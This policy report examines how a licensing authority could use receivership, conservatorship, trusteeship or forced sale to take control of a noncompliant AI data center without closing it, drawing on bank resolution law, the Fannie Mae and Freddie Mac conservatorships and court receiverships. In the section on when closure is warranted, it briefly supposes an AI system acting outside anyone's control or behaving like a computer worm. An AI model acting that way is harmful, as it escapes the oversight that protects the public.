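# Receivership, conservatorship and forced transfer of a noncompliant AI data center

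## Why take over a data center instead of shutting it

Receivership, conservatorship and forced sale change who controls a business while it keeps operating. Courts and governments have used these and similar legal devices on banks, utilities, prisons, steel mills and energy companies. A government could in principle also use them on an AI data center if its operator violates the conditions for running it.

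An AI data center is one or more buildings full of chips made for AI. Companies use it to train models, which means running the long computation that produces an AI system, and to run finished models for customers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites, counts neighboring buildings as one data center when they share a hardware owner or facility operator. The largest on its list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts.

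Suppose a licensing authority, a public body that issues and can withdraw permission to operate a data center, finds a serious breach. It fines the operator and orders it to stop, but the operator pays the fines and carries on. The authority can now close the site, or it can leave the machines running and put someone else in charge. (The authority is hypothetical, since the United States has no single comprehensive framework for data centers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026).) "Takeover" is the general word for any measure that moves control of a working facility away from its operator without closing it.

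### What closure destroys

Closure has advantages. An official can order it in one sentence, nobody has to understand how the machines work, and an inspector can check compliance by reading the electricity meter.

Much of the harm from shutting a data center falls on people who did nothing wrong. AI developers often rent computing power instead of building their own because the machines require so much money up front, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper also warns that an attack on a large deployment of AI models could shut down dozens of critical services across a country. Even a justified closure order would stop the same services. The paper presents such an outage as a possibility and does not measure it, and the actual damage would depend on how many customers keep a second supplier.

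Shutting a data center can harm tenants who had no part in the operator's breach. Heffernan's *SpaceX*, an investor's blog post, cites press reports that Anthropic rents the whole Colossus 1 site in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and that Google and Reflection AI rent capacity from the same company for $920 million and $150 million a month. The figures call for some caution, but if they are roughly right, shutting SpaceX's Memphis sites over a breach by SpaceX would also take machines away from three other AI developers.

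Closure also uses up time that the chips' owner cannot get back. Oracle, a cloud computing company, began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips to the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in June 2025, according to OpenAI. By November 20, 2026, Oracle expected racks of the next generation, Vera Rubin, at another Texas campus within weeks, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. A six-month closure would take up a third of the roughly eighteen months between the two deliveries.

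A chip can still earn rent after a better one ships. Heffernan quotes Elon Musk's count of the chips in Colossus 1, most of which are H100s and H200s, which are older than the GB200. The site still reportedly earns $1.25 billion a month. At that price, shutting it would lose roughly $40 million in rent a day. The shutdown would also use up some of the years in which the chips can earn that rent, and chips have fewer of those years than a building does.

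Customers' dependence on a data center also weakens the threat to shut it down, because the operator can guess that the authority will hesitate to cut them off. The operator has more reason to believe a threat of takeover, since it would bear the loss while customers stayed connected. This holds only if someone competent is ready to run the data center.

### When closure is still the right answer

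The case for keeping a data center running assumes that the work on its machines is worth continuing, and sometimes it isn't. If the breach was letting a developer train a model that the authority considers too dangerous to build, a new manager who continues the training run hasn't fixed the problem. Continuing is also wrong if an AI system is acting outside anyone's control, because each further hour gives it more opportunity to do harm. In both cases the machines should stop, even though this means losing rent.

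Stopping the dangerous work does not have to mean stopping the whole site, though. Heim and colleagues write that a compute provider, their term for a company that supplies computing power, could cut off an unlicensed customer, refuse to deploy a model that breaks the rules, or disable a system that behaves like a computer worm. The authority needs neither closure nor takeover if the operator will take these steps when asked. If the operator refuses, a takeover puts someone in charge who will. The best argument for takeover in safety cases is probably that it can allow a narrow stop when the only other choice is to stop everything.

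Stopping only the dangerous job requires knowing which job it is. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably tell training from everyday use, and can count the computing power a job consumes, from data they already hold for billing and similar purposes. Providers can't answer finer questions, such as what data a model is training on, without access to the customer's own code and data. A new manager would have the same limited information. If the manager knows that one of forty tenants is doing something dangerous but not which one, the safe course is to halt all forty and investigate. Closure is also easier to justify when the operator and the developer are one company or close partners, because the site may then have little innocent work to protect.

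The choice between closure and takeover is not always final. An authority could halt the machines for a week, inspect them, and restart them under a new manager. Closing a data center stops computation only at that site, so a developer that keeps a copy of its model elsewhere can still run it there.

### The layers of a data center

A data center can have more than one owner, and it has at least six layers: the land and building, the power supply, the chips, the control software, the tenants and the model weights. The control software allocates machines, admits users and schedules work, and companies often run it from outside the facility. A tenant is a customer that rents much or all of the computing capacity. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

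The public record on the Abilene campus shows that different companies can hold these layers. Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in a trade directory; the local utility is AEP Texas. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) reports that Lancium's role is limited to finding the land and providing the power infrastructure. Lancium is a portfolio company of the investment firm Blackstone, and Nvidia has bought a stake, as Lancium (2026) announced. Lancium also raised $600 million of debt in 2025. The collateral agent, which holds security on the lenders' behalf, is Wilmington Trust, according to Mintz (2026), the law firm that advised it.

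Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, leases the land from Lancium. A $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the advisory firm Primary Digital Infrastructure is developing the eight buildings (Crusoe, 2025). JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing*, 2025) and supplied $7.1 billion of debt for the second (Bisnow, *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*).

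Oracle has agreed to lease the site for 15 years. According to a press account quoted by the technology blogger Siegler, Oracle buys the chips and leases the computing power to OpenAI, and Stargate, the venture whose name the campus carries, had not itself invested in the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* also lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The control software is Oracle's too, since the campus runs on the company's cloud service, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. CNA reports that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene. During training, the model's weights were stored on Oracle's chips, in buildings belonging to the joint venture, on Lancium's land.

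Epoch AI estimates that the finished campus holds the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, uses 824 megawatts for computing and cost $31.2 billion. It dates completion to November 1, 2026, but it extrapolated that date from satellite images for the last two buildings. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and on November 20 it still called the campus "nearly complete".

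From here on, "operator" means the company that runs the computers day to day, since a licensing authority would care more about that company than about the one that runs the building. Oracle is therefore the operator at Abilene. Epoch AI calls Oracle the chip owner instead, because it uses "facility operator" for the company that runs the building.

If a government took over only Lancium's position, it could cut the grid supply but could not start a computing job. With only the joint venture's position, it would control access to the building and perhaps the cooling, but it would have a tenant with a 15-year lease. Oracle's position would be the most useful because it includes the chips and the software that assigns work to them. But that software belongs to a cloud service with customers far beyond Abilene, and a manager appointed to run one site would depend on Oracle's engineers elsewhere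 to keep it working. With only OpenAI's position, the government could direct what OpenAI trains, but someone else would still own the machines.

Closing a data center is legally and practically much simpler than taking it over. Anyone who controls the electricity, the building, the chips or the software can stop the whole site, but a manager who wants to keep it running needs control of all of them, or at least the cooperation of everyone who has it. Getting this control or cooperation is the main difficulty in any takeover.

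The tenant layer is the easiest to change, at least early on. Crusoe first planned the expansion next to the eight buildings for OpenAI and Oracle. Nvidia and Meta reportedly took an interest, and Microsoft ended up with it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. This is mildly encouraging for finding a new occupant for a seized site, but only mildly, because Microsoft took the expansion before it was finished, when there was no running work to preserve. An order that shut off everything on Lancium's land would also affect Microsoft, a bystander, along with OpenAI.

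### The example facility

Abilene is too big and too unusual to use as the example throughout, so this report uses a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center instead. That is about as much power as one building at Abilene, where each uses about 103 megawatts for computing, and about a twelfth of Colossus 2's power.

The data center involves five kinds of party. A landlord owns the land, the building and the electrical equipment. A chip owner bought the chips with borrowed money, and its lenders can claim them if it stops paying. An operator runs the computers under contract, using control software that it manages partly from another state. The main tenant, an AI developer, rents most of the computing capacity to train and run its models. Smaller customers unconnected to the main tenant rent the rest.

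The operator holds the license and has broken its conditions, but it owns neither the building nor the chips. This makes the example harder than Abilene, where one company both owns the chips and runs them. The harder case is useful because the authority faces a wrongdoer with very little property to seize.

### The devices compared

A receiver is a person or agency appointed to take charge of property or a business, to preserve it, sell it or wind it up. The receiver makes decisions in the owner's place and answers to the court or agency that made the appointment. In December 2025 a federal court in Illinois appointed a receiver over Foreside Management Company after finding that the defendants had disobeyed an injunction. His powers included enforcing the injunction and overseeing the move of the company's care clients to new providers, according to FedReceiver's *Federal Court Appoints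 Stephen J. Donell as Receiver Over Foreside Management Company* (2026), a press release from his own firm. The case was a private franchise dispute, but a licensing authority would have the same sequence in mind, in which the owner disobeys an order and a neutral manager then takes over and protects the customers.

A conservator also takes over running a business, but aims to restore it to sound condition and may then return it to its owners. If the business cannot be restored, a receiver may take over.

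Under direct operation, the state takes possession of the facility and runs it with its own officials or a contractor it picks. The owner keeps title and normally expects to get the facility back when the emergency or default is over.

A trustee here exercises an owner's voting or management rights for a limited time while the owner keeps title. The company keeps its staff, contracts and bank accounts, but the power to appoint directors and instruct managers passes to the trustee.

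A forced sale, or compelled divestiture, is an order requiring an owner to sell a business or facility to an approved buyer by a deadline. The buyer of a data center would have to be, or bring in, a compliant operator, meaning a replacement that the licensing authority accepts as able and willing to meet the license conditions.

Two similar measures, monitoring and nationalization, do not belong on this list. A monitor enters the facility, reads records, interviews staff and reports to the authority or a court, but cannot give orders. If the operator ignores the monitor's advice, the monitor can only record this and leave the authority to act. Nationalization transfers title to the state. In the United States, the government would have to pay just compensation, which the Constitution requires when it takes private property for public use. A takeover can also lead to a claim for compensation,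 but it does not begin by making the state the owner.

In the table, "owner" means the owner of whatever the order covers, which may be a company, a building or a set of chips. The entries show the usual pattern, but some statutes differ.

| Measure | Who holds title? | Who decides? | Who gains or loses while it lasts? | How does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Usually the owner; some statutes pass title to the receiver | The receiver, under a court or agency | Creditors first, then the owner | Sale, winding up or return |
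| Conservator | Usually the owner, with the same exception | The conservator | The business, and through it creditors and owners | Return to the owners, or receivership |
| Direct operation by the state | The owner | Officials or their contractor | The owner or the state, depending on the statute | The state hands the facility back |
| Trustee | The owner | The trustee, within the rights that the order covers | The owner, though the order may hold back payments | The rights revert, or the owner sells |
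| Forced sale | The owner, then the buyer | The owner within limits, then the buyer | The owner, who also bears a low price | The sale completes |
| Monitor | The owner | The operator, as before | The owner | The monitor's term runs out |
| Nationalization | The state | The state | The state, which owes the former owner compensation | No fixed end; the state may sell |
| Closure | The owner | The authority decides whether the site may reopen | Owner, lenders and customers all lose | Reopening, sale or dismantling |

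A takeover differs from monitoring and closure in who runs the data center. A monitor leaves the operator in charge, while closure ends operations. In a takeover, a receiver, conservator, trustee or state official can assume control immediately, while the old owner and its creditors keep most of the gains and losses. This protects public funds, but it also means that someone is managing other people's money at their risk. A forced sale transfers control only when the buyer takes over, so the authority may need another legal measure to hold the site until then.

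For the example facility, the column on title is of limited help, because a receiver over the operator would get only staff, software access and contracts. The landlord would still own the building and the chip owner the chips, and either could object to the new manager. The main tenant might also leave. According to Heffernan, Google's contract in Memphis allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. If the main tenant has similar terms, a conservator who needs a year to fix the operator's problems could lose most of the business in the first three months.

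## How bank regulators use receivership and conservatorship

In the example facility, the landlord, the lenders and the main tenant could each make trouble for a new manager. Banks face a worse version of this problem because depositors can withdraw their money in an afternoon. Congress therefore gave one agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), very strong powers over any bank it takes over. The FDIC insures each depositor for up to $250,000 at each bank, using a fund that banks pay into. Its takeover powers are mostly in title 12, section 1821 of the U.S. Code, *Insurance Funds*.

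### The grounds for taking over a bank

Usually a state or federal bank supervisor decides that a bank cannot continue and appoints the FDIC as conservator or receiver. The FDIC can also appoint itself if a legal ground exists and the appointment is necessary to reduce a loss, or the risk of a loss, to its insurance fund.

Section 1821 lists thirteen grounds. Most are about money, such as having fewer assets than debts, too little capital, or no realistic way to pay depositors. But some concern misconduct, and these apply even to a bank that can pay everyone it owes:

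- The bank willfully violates a cease-and-desist order that has become final.
- The bank conceals its books, records or assets, or refuses to let an examiner inspect them.
- A court finds the bank guilty of money laundering or a related offense, and the Attorney General notifies the regulators.

Other violations of law count only if they are likely to make the bank insolvent, weaken it, or seriously harm its depositors or the insurance fund.

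The first ground fits the operator in this report's example almost exactly, since that operator pays its fines and carries on. A licensing statute could copy it with few changes. But it requires a final order, so if orders become final only after appeals, an operator can delay a takeover by litigating. The concealment ground has no such delay, so an operator that locks out inspectors could be taken over sooner than one that lets them in and ignores what they tell it.

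A bank's board can also consent to receivership or conservatorship, and directors who do so in good faith are not liable to shareholders for it. This provision would be useful to copy for data centers, because a new manager would badly want the old management's cooperation, and directors who fear being sued for consenting have a reason to resist.

It is hard to know how well the misconduct grounds work against a solvent and defiant company. The two famous cases described below provide little evidence, because Silicon Valley Bank failed in a run and the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac consented to conservatorship.

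### What the FDIC controls after the appointment

When the FDIC is appointed receiver or conservator, it automatically acquires all the rights, titles and powers of the bank, and those its shareholders, directors and officers hold with respect to it, without a shareholder vote or a new deed for each building. It can operate the bank, collect what borrowers owe, merge the bank with another, or transfer its assets and debts without the consent of the other parties to its contracts. A transfer to an existing bank, however, needs approval from that bank's federal regulator.

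The FDIC can also repudiate, or refuse to perform, a contract that it considers burdensome, if doing so helps the orderly running of the bank's affairs. It must decide within a reasonable time. The other party can claim its direct losses, but not lost profits or punitive damages. If the bank was renting a building, the landlord gets rent up to the repudiation but no penalty for the years left on the lease.

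When the bank is the landlord, however, its tenant may stay for the rest of the lease and deduct from the rent any damages from services that the landlord no longer provides. A similar rule would protect the occupant of a data center if the company in receivership owned the building. But deducting damages from the rent would help little if the landlord stopped providing cooling, because the chips would still overheat.

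The opposite power, to hold other parties to their contracts, is more valuable for a data center. Many commercial contracts let one side leave if the other becomes insolvent or a receiver takes over. The FDIC can enforce most contracts despite such clauses. Most counterparties also can't terminate a contract with the bank or seize its property without permission during the first 45 days of a conservatorship or the first 90 days of a receivership.

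If a data center law had the same freeze, a main tenant with the right to leave on 90 days' notice could not give that notice until day 45 of a conservatorship. The earliest it could leave would move from day 90 to day 135. The extra 45 days would help the conservator but would be well short of the year it might need.

The freeze would also not fully protect the chips in the example facility, because it covers only the property of the company in receivership and another company owns the chips. The chip owner could not cancel its contract with the operator during the freeze, but if it stopped paying its own lenders, they could still claim the chips. Even when the FDIC takes over a bank, it generally cannot cancel a lender's valid security interest. To stop the chip owner's lenders from taking the chips, a data center statute would have to extend the freeze to companies that have broken no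 rule.

Congress made an exception for swaps, repurchase agreements and similar financial contracts, whose value can change in hours. If the FDIC becomes receiver, the other party can close out such a contract after 5 p.m. on the next business day, unless the FDIC has moved it to another institution by then. A tenant running a medical or emergency service on rented chips could similarly argue that it should be free to leave quickly.

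### How a conservator differs from a receiver

A conservator has to make a bank sound and solvent again, while a receiver can liquidate the bank and pay claims in a fixed order. The receiver's expenses come first, followed by deposits, other general debts, subordinated debts and shareholders. Secured lenders are outside this order, up to the value of their collateral.

| | Conservator | Receiver |
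|---|---|---|
| Main task | Restore the bank and preserve its assets | Sell or wind up the bank and pay claims |
| Role of the bank's usual supervisor | Continues to supervise the bank | Cannot direct the receiver |
| Temporary successor bank | Not among the conservator's listed powers | The receiver can set one up |
| Pause in lawsuits, on request | Up to 45 days | Up to 90 days |
| Freeze on ending most contracts | 45 days | 90 days |

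The two roles overlap a good deal, and a conservatorship often doesn't end with the old owners getting their bank back. After IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, failed in July 2008, the FDIC moved its business into a new institution, which it ran as conservator. The FDIC sold the business to private investors in March 2009.

### Bridge banks and the least-cost rule

A bridge bank is a temporary new bank that takes over the working parts of a failed one. The FDIC organizes it, and the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, grants its charter. The FDIC appoints a board of five to ten people and can supply operating money in place of capital. It also chooses which assets and debts to transfer to the bridge bank. The rest, usually including the shareholders' interests, stays in the receivership.

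Before setting up a bridge bank, the FDIC must find that running it would cost no more than it saves in liquidation costs, that the community needs the service, or that continued operation is in the best interest of depositors or the public. A bridge bank lasts two years, with up to three one-year extensions. If the FDIC hasn't sold or merged the bank by then, it must start dissolving it.

The bridge bank is probably the most promising part of bank law for a data center. A bridge operator could take over the old operator's staff, customer contracts and software licenses, while the fines, lawsuits and guilty managers stayed with the old company. It would need its own license from its first day, as a bridge bank needs a charter, and the control software would have to recognize it as the new administrator. The FDIC must also prohibit the sale of a failed bank's assets to certain buyers, including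 former officers who took a material part in transactions that caused the bank substantial losses. The same ban would stop a data center's old managers from regaining control by buying it.

The least-cost rule, in neighboring section 1823 of the U.S. Code, requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs the insurance fund least when it gives financial help with a bank failure. The FDIC compares the options at present value, discounting future payments and receipts to what they are worth today, and keeps a record of its assumptions.

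For example, suppose a failed bank has $10 billion of insured deposits and assets that should bring the FDIC $8 billion. Liquidation would cost the fund at most $2 billion. Suppose a buyer will take the insured deposits and the assets in return for $1.5 billion from the fund. If liquidation would cost the full $2 billion, the sale is cheaper, at least by this measure. The FDIC can't spend more to protect uninsured depositors, but a buyer may choose to take on their deposits if this doesn't increase the fund's loss.

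A licensing authority could not copy this rule unchanged. It needs a buyer who will obey the license, and the highest bidder might plan to save money on compliance. The authority would have to decide which bidders are acceptable before comparing their prices.

There is an exception for systemic risk, meaning danger to the wider economy or financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend using it in writing, and the Treasury Secretary must approve it after consulting the President. The FDIC must then recover the resulting loss through a special charge on banks, their holding companies, or both. Congress's auditor reviews the decision, including its likely effect on how banks and uninsured depositors behave.

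### What the courts can review

When the FDIC appoints itself conservator or receiver of a bank, the bank has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove it. The court decides on the merits whether to remove the FDIC or dismiss the case. Apart from this and a few other routes listed in the statute, no court may restrain the FDIC's exercise of its powers as conservator or receiver. Creditors must normally take their claims to the receiver first. The receiver has 180 days to decide, and a creditor whose claim fails then has 60 days to seek further review or go to court.

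Most of the legal argument over a takeover happens after control of the bank has changed. The FDIC sold Silicon Valley Bank's main business 17 days after the bank closed, less than the 30 days a bank has to sue when the FDIC appoints itself receiver. An owner could therefore win in court after the business has been sold to someone else.

Bank regulators act before a hearing because advance warning can set off a run. A data center regulator would have a similar reason, since a warned operator could copy model weights or lock out its successor. But the case for acting first is weaker for breaches like late reporting, where taking a week to hold a hearing would do little harm.

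### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for technology startups and their investors. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and planned to raise capital. The next day customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. California's bank regulator closed SVB on Friday, March 10, and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

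At first the FDIC followed its ordinary procedure. It created a new institution to give insured depositors access to their money by Monday. Uninsured depositors would get part of their money within a week and a claim on the receivership for the rest. Most of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, so many startups did not know whether they could pay their staff.

On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury Secretary approved the systemic-risk exception for SVB and for Signature Bank, a New York bank that also failed that weekend. On Monday the FDIC moved all of SVB's deposits and nearly all of its assets into Silicon Valley Bridge Bank, and customers regained access to all their money. The FDIC replaced SVB's leadership, bringing in Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of Fannie Mae, as chief executive. It also offered SVB's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay, because it still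 needed people who knew the bank's systems.

First Citizens Bank took over the bridge bank's deposits and branches on March 27. It also bought about $72 billion of loans at a discount of $16.5 billion. The FDIC kept about $90 billion of securities and other assets to sell later. At the time, it estimated that SVB's failure would cost the insurance fund about $20 billion.

The exact loss will be known only when the receiverships end. Later public estimates mostly combine SVB with Signature Bank. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses* (2023) put the combined loss at $18.7 billion, of which $16.3 billion came from protecting uninsured depositors. By March 31, 2024, the FDIC had raised these estimates to $22.5 billion and $19.2 billion. The estimated loss from protecting uninsured depositors then fell to $16.7 billion by September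 30, 2025, according to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025).

Other banks are paying for the protection of uninsured depositors. The FDIC's *Final Rule on Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) placed the charge on the banks that benefited most from the rescue. In practice, the FDIC based the charge on the uninsured deposits each banking organization held at the end of 2022, excluding the first $5 billion. Only 114 banking organizations had to pay, while the FDIC insured 4,388 institutions as of September 2025.

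The rate was 3.36 basis points (hundredths of one percent) a quarter. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would pay the charge on $100 billion, or $33.6 million a quarter. The FDIC planned eight quarterly collections and cut the last one to 2.97 basis points to avoid collecting too much, so this bank would pay about $265 million in all.

The amount could still change. A trust that took over the claims of SVB's former parent company says the receivership owes it a $1.71 billion deposit. The FDIC disputes this but assumes in its loss estimate that the trust will win. If the FDIC has collected too much, it will reduce the banks' later insurance premiums. If it has collected too little, it will charge them one more time.

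The SVB case is good evidence that an agency can replace a large company's management over a weekend while customers keep using the service, but weaker evidence that it can do so cheaply. The FDIC avoided a longer interruption for uninsured depositors partly by setting aside its least-cost rule, which it could do because it had a fund to draw on and could charge the banking industry afterwards.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2008

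Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, package them into securities and guarantee payment to investors. They support roughly 70% of US home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). Private shareholders owned both companies when the housing market collapsed. In September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), became their conservator.

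The FHFA acts under its own statute, *12 USC 4617*. The agency's director can appoint it as conservator or receiver for "reorganizing, rehabilitating, or winding up" a company's affairs. The law therefore allowed the companies to be returned to their shareholders but did not guarantee it.

The Treasury agreed to put in money whenever either company's debts exceeded its assets, up to $100 billion each, a limit it later raised. In return it received senior preferred stock, which ranked ahead of the other shares and paid a 10% annual dividend, and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock for a token price. The companies eventually drew about $190 billion, and for a while they used some of that money to pay the Treasury's dividend.

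In August 2012 the Treasury and the FHFA replaced the 10% dividend with the net worth sweep, which required the companies to pay the Treasury any net worth above a small reserve each quarter. This ended the circular borrowing, but the companies soon became very profitable. They paid about $130 billion in 2013, when the old dividend would have been roughly $19 billion. By 2019 they had paid about $300 billion in total, none of which reduced the original amount they owed.

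Shareholders sued, arguing that a conservator must preserve a company's assets and that the FHFA was giving them away. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FHFA had acted within its powers as conservator, so the statute barred courts from interfering. The Court reasoned that the FHFA could rehabilitate the companies in a way that served its own interests and, by extension, the public's, even if another approach would have been better for the companies. It also held that the President must be able to remove the FHFA's director at will.

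The FDIC's statute similarly lets the agency take authorized actions that it considers in the best interests of the bank, its depositors or the FDIC itself. If a data center statute borrowed that wording, a conservator might be able to direct computing power or revenue toward the authority's own purposes, and the owner would have difficulty stopping it.

The shareholders did better with a different claim, that the sweep had violated their rights under their shares. A jury agreed in 2023. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment of about $812 million, and in October it refused to rehear the case, according to *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*, a market news item from Asianet Newsable. The judgment is less than 0.3% of what the companies had paid the Treasury by 2019.

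### Is conservatorship temporary?

Delouya (2026) writes in *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* that the government meant the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to be temporary. It is now in its nineteenth year. President Trump tried and failed to end it in his first term. In August 2025 his administration began planning to sell up to $30 billion of shares, but Coen (2026) warned in *Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the First Time Aren’t on Power Finance* that the necessary new capital rules could delay an exit beyond January 2029.

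Bill Pulte became director of the FHFA, the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, in 2025. He fired many of the two companies' board members and made himself chairman of both. Federal law forbids the FHFA's director to hold any office at either company, according to KIOS, but the agency maintains that he has the authority. In June 2026 Trump also made him acting director of national intelligence. Jaret Seiberg, a housing policy analyst quoted by Delouya, doubted that anyone could end the conservatorships while spending most of his time on national security.

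*How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) reported that the effort had collapsed by November 2026. The month before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the administration expected to address the companies' ownership "next year or the year after", according to Asianet Newsable. Even a decision about ownership might not return control to the shareholders.

The conservatorship has lasted so long for several reasons. Investors in mortgage securities count on the government's backing, and many experts think they would demand higher returns without it, which would raise mortgage rates. The Treasury also has a large financial interest in the outcome. Since 2019 it has let the companies keep earnings in exchange for increasing its claim on the companies, which Asianet Newsable puts at roughly $388 billion. Converting that claim into common stock could leave the existing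 common shareholders with very little. Finally, the conservatorship has no deadline, whereas a bridge bank can last five years at most.

Conservatorship is meant to be temporary but may not be. IndyMac's ended in eight months because the FDIC wanted to sell the bank and found a buyer. The conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac continued because every way of ending them would have hurt someone, while continuing them was easy.

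A single 100-megawatt data center would be much easier to release from conservatorship, since the national mortgage market doesn't depend on it. But customers could come to prefer a government-backed operator, and an agency that controls scarce computing power could find reasons to keep it. Eighteen years is about twelve times the gap between the two chip deliveries at Oracle's Texas sites. A conservator who stayed nearly that long would have to replace the chips repeatedly, which means raising money and making long-term business decisions for the owner.

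### Which of the banks' advantages data centers have

**Prior supervision.** The FDIC knows a lot about a bank before taking it over. Banks file regular financial reports in a standard format, and examiners inspect the banks. When a bank fails, its supervisor must give its records on the bank to the receiver. Because the FDIC already had this kind of information, it could base the special assessment on deposits from before the crisis.

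The United States has no comparable system for AI data centers. Outsiders can estimate a site's power from satellite images, but a new manager needs to know who holds the administrator accounts and what each tenant is running. This is the easiest gap to close, because a license could require the operator to file this information and keep it current.

**Banks fund the FDIC's deposit insurance.** The FDIC's fund held $145.3 billion on June 30, 2025, and most of its growth came from charges on banks, according to RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). That was 1.36% of insured deposits, just above the legal minimum of 1.35%. The ratio had reached 1.43% by the first quarter of 2026, according to the FDIC (2026), against a long-term target of 2%.

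AI data centers have no such fund. A manager of the example facility would need money for electricity and wages from the first day, perhaps before any tenant had paid. Data center companies could finance a similar fund, but their contributions would be harder to set than deposit insurance premiums because far fewer companies would share a large loss and there is little history from which to predict one.

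The FDIC's staff have plenty of practice with bank failures, having handled 465 between 2008 and 2012. The agency can also hire private firms to manage and sell assets when that is practical and cost-effective.

No regulator appears to have placed an AI data center in receivership. The people who can run large groups of AI chips mostly work for operators, cloud companies and AI developers. An authority could hire some of them or sign a standby contract with another operator, but it would still have to carry out its first takeover without anyone who had done one before.

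When a bank fails, the FDIC can look for a buyer among other insured banks and savings institutions, of which there were 4,238 in the second quarter of 2026 (FDIC, 2026). Few could absorb a bank as large as SVB, but any bank that bids already has a charter and a supervisor, so the FDIC does not have to vet an unknown buyer from scratch over a weekend.

Data centers have some potential buyers, since demand for computing power is strong, as Microsoft's move into Abilene suggests. But few companies can run such a site, and some of them compete with its main tenant. An AI developer might refuse to leave its model weights on machines that a rival had just taken over. If operators needed licenses, the authority could at least list acceptable buyers in advance.

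Bank deposits are entries in a ledger, so a new bank can take responsibility for them overnight without depositors doing anything. Loans follow standard forms that other banks know how to value.

Some parts of a data center are similarly standard. A buyer can look up what an Nvidia H100 does and roughly what it rents for. But the chips are useful only with the right network, cooling and control software, which can differ from site to site. A single appointment gave SVB's receiver the bank's records and the legal power to move its accounts, but at the example facility, an appointment over the operator alone would not cover the chips or the building.

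## Receivers appointed by courts

The FDIC takes over a bank first and defends the decision in court afterwards. Without a similar statute, a licensing authority would have to persuade a judge before it could change anything at the data center. Judges can put an outsider in charge of a business or public service, and have done so with apartment buildings, railroads, prisons and a city's water supply.

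### How a judge comes to appoint a receiver

A receivership has to be part of a lawsuit about something else. The Supreme Court said in *Gordon v. Washington* (1935) that it is only a means to some legitimate end. To put a data center under new management, the authority would therefore need a separate claim, such as a suit to enforce the license conditions. It could then ask for a receiver on the ground that orders and fines had failed or plainly would fail.

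Lenders often ask courts to appoint a receiver when a borrower stops paying. In September 2026 a lender asked a Colorado judge for a receiver over a Denver property, saying the borrower had defaulted on a $170 million mortgage, according to Dupont's *Receiver Needed For Apt. After $170M Default, Lender Says* (2026). The lender wanted the judge to act *ex parte*, that is, before the borrower could respond. Judges are wary of *ex parte* requests, but there would be good reason to make one if a data center's operator might copy model weights once warned.

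The judge's order lists what the receiver may do. After hearing two days of evidence, a state court in San Diego appointed a receiver over Mount Acadia Senior Properties, which was developing a senior living facility. The order suspended all the powers of the company's directors, officers and managers and gave those powers to the receiver, according to Mondaq's *Bankruptcy Court Holds That Receivership Order Divests Debtor’s Manager Of Authority*. The receiver also had to swear an oath and post a bond, a guarantee that can compensate people if the receiver misuses the position.

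After that, the receiver files regular reports with the court, asks permission for large sales and submits bills for the judge to approve. The receiver's fees normally come out of the property or business, so a receiver over a company with no income may have trouble getting paid. At the end, the receiver files a final account, and the judge issues a discharge, which ends the receiver's duties.

### Protecting a lender or enforcing the law

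A commercial receiver, like the one in San Diego, protects the property that secures a loan until the lender can recover its money. An institutional receiver makes an institution such as a prison or utility obey the law, even if complying costs more than breaking the law did.

The two kinds of receiver could give opposite instructions at a data center. If the main tenant were training a forbidden model, a receiver working to repay the chip owner's lenders would have a financial reason to let the training continue, because the rent pays the loan. A receiver enforcing the license would stop the training. A licensing authority therefore needs an institutional receiver, and should probably go to court before the lenders do.

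Institutional receivers are harder to get. Judges usually ask whether contempt findings and monitors have already failed, whether delay would cause serious harm, whether the current leaders are able and willing to comply, and whether a receiver would do any better. In prison cases, a federal statute also forbids judges to go further than necessary to correct the violation. Judges treat the remedy as a last resort, so the institution is usually in terrible condition by the time the receiver arrives.

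### Medical care in California's prisons

In 2001, prisoners sued California over their medical care in the case known as *Plata*. The state settled the next year and promised reforms, but did not carry them out. In 2005, Judge Thelton Henderson found that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six to seven days. He appointed Robert Sillen, a hospital administrator, as receiver in February 2006 and replaced him with the law professor J. Clark Kelso in January 2008.

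The receiver got all the powers the head of the state's corrections department had over prison medicine. He could hire and fire staff, sign contracts and set the budget, and the state had to pay. If a state law stood in his way, he could ask the judge to waive it. But when Kelso asked for $8 billion to build medical facilities in 2008, the state refused, and he had to fight for it in court.
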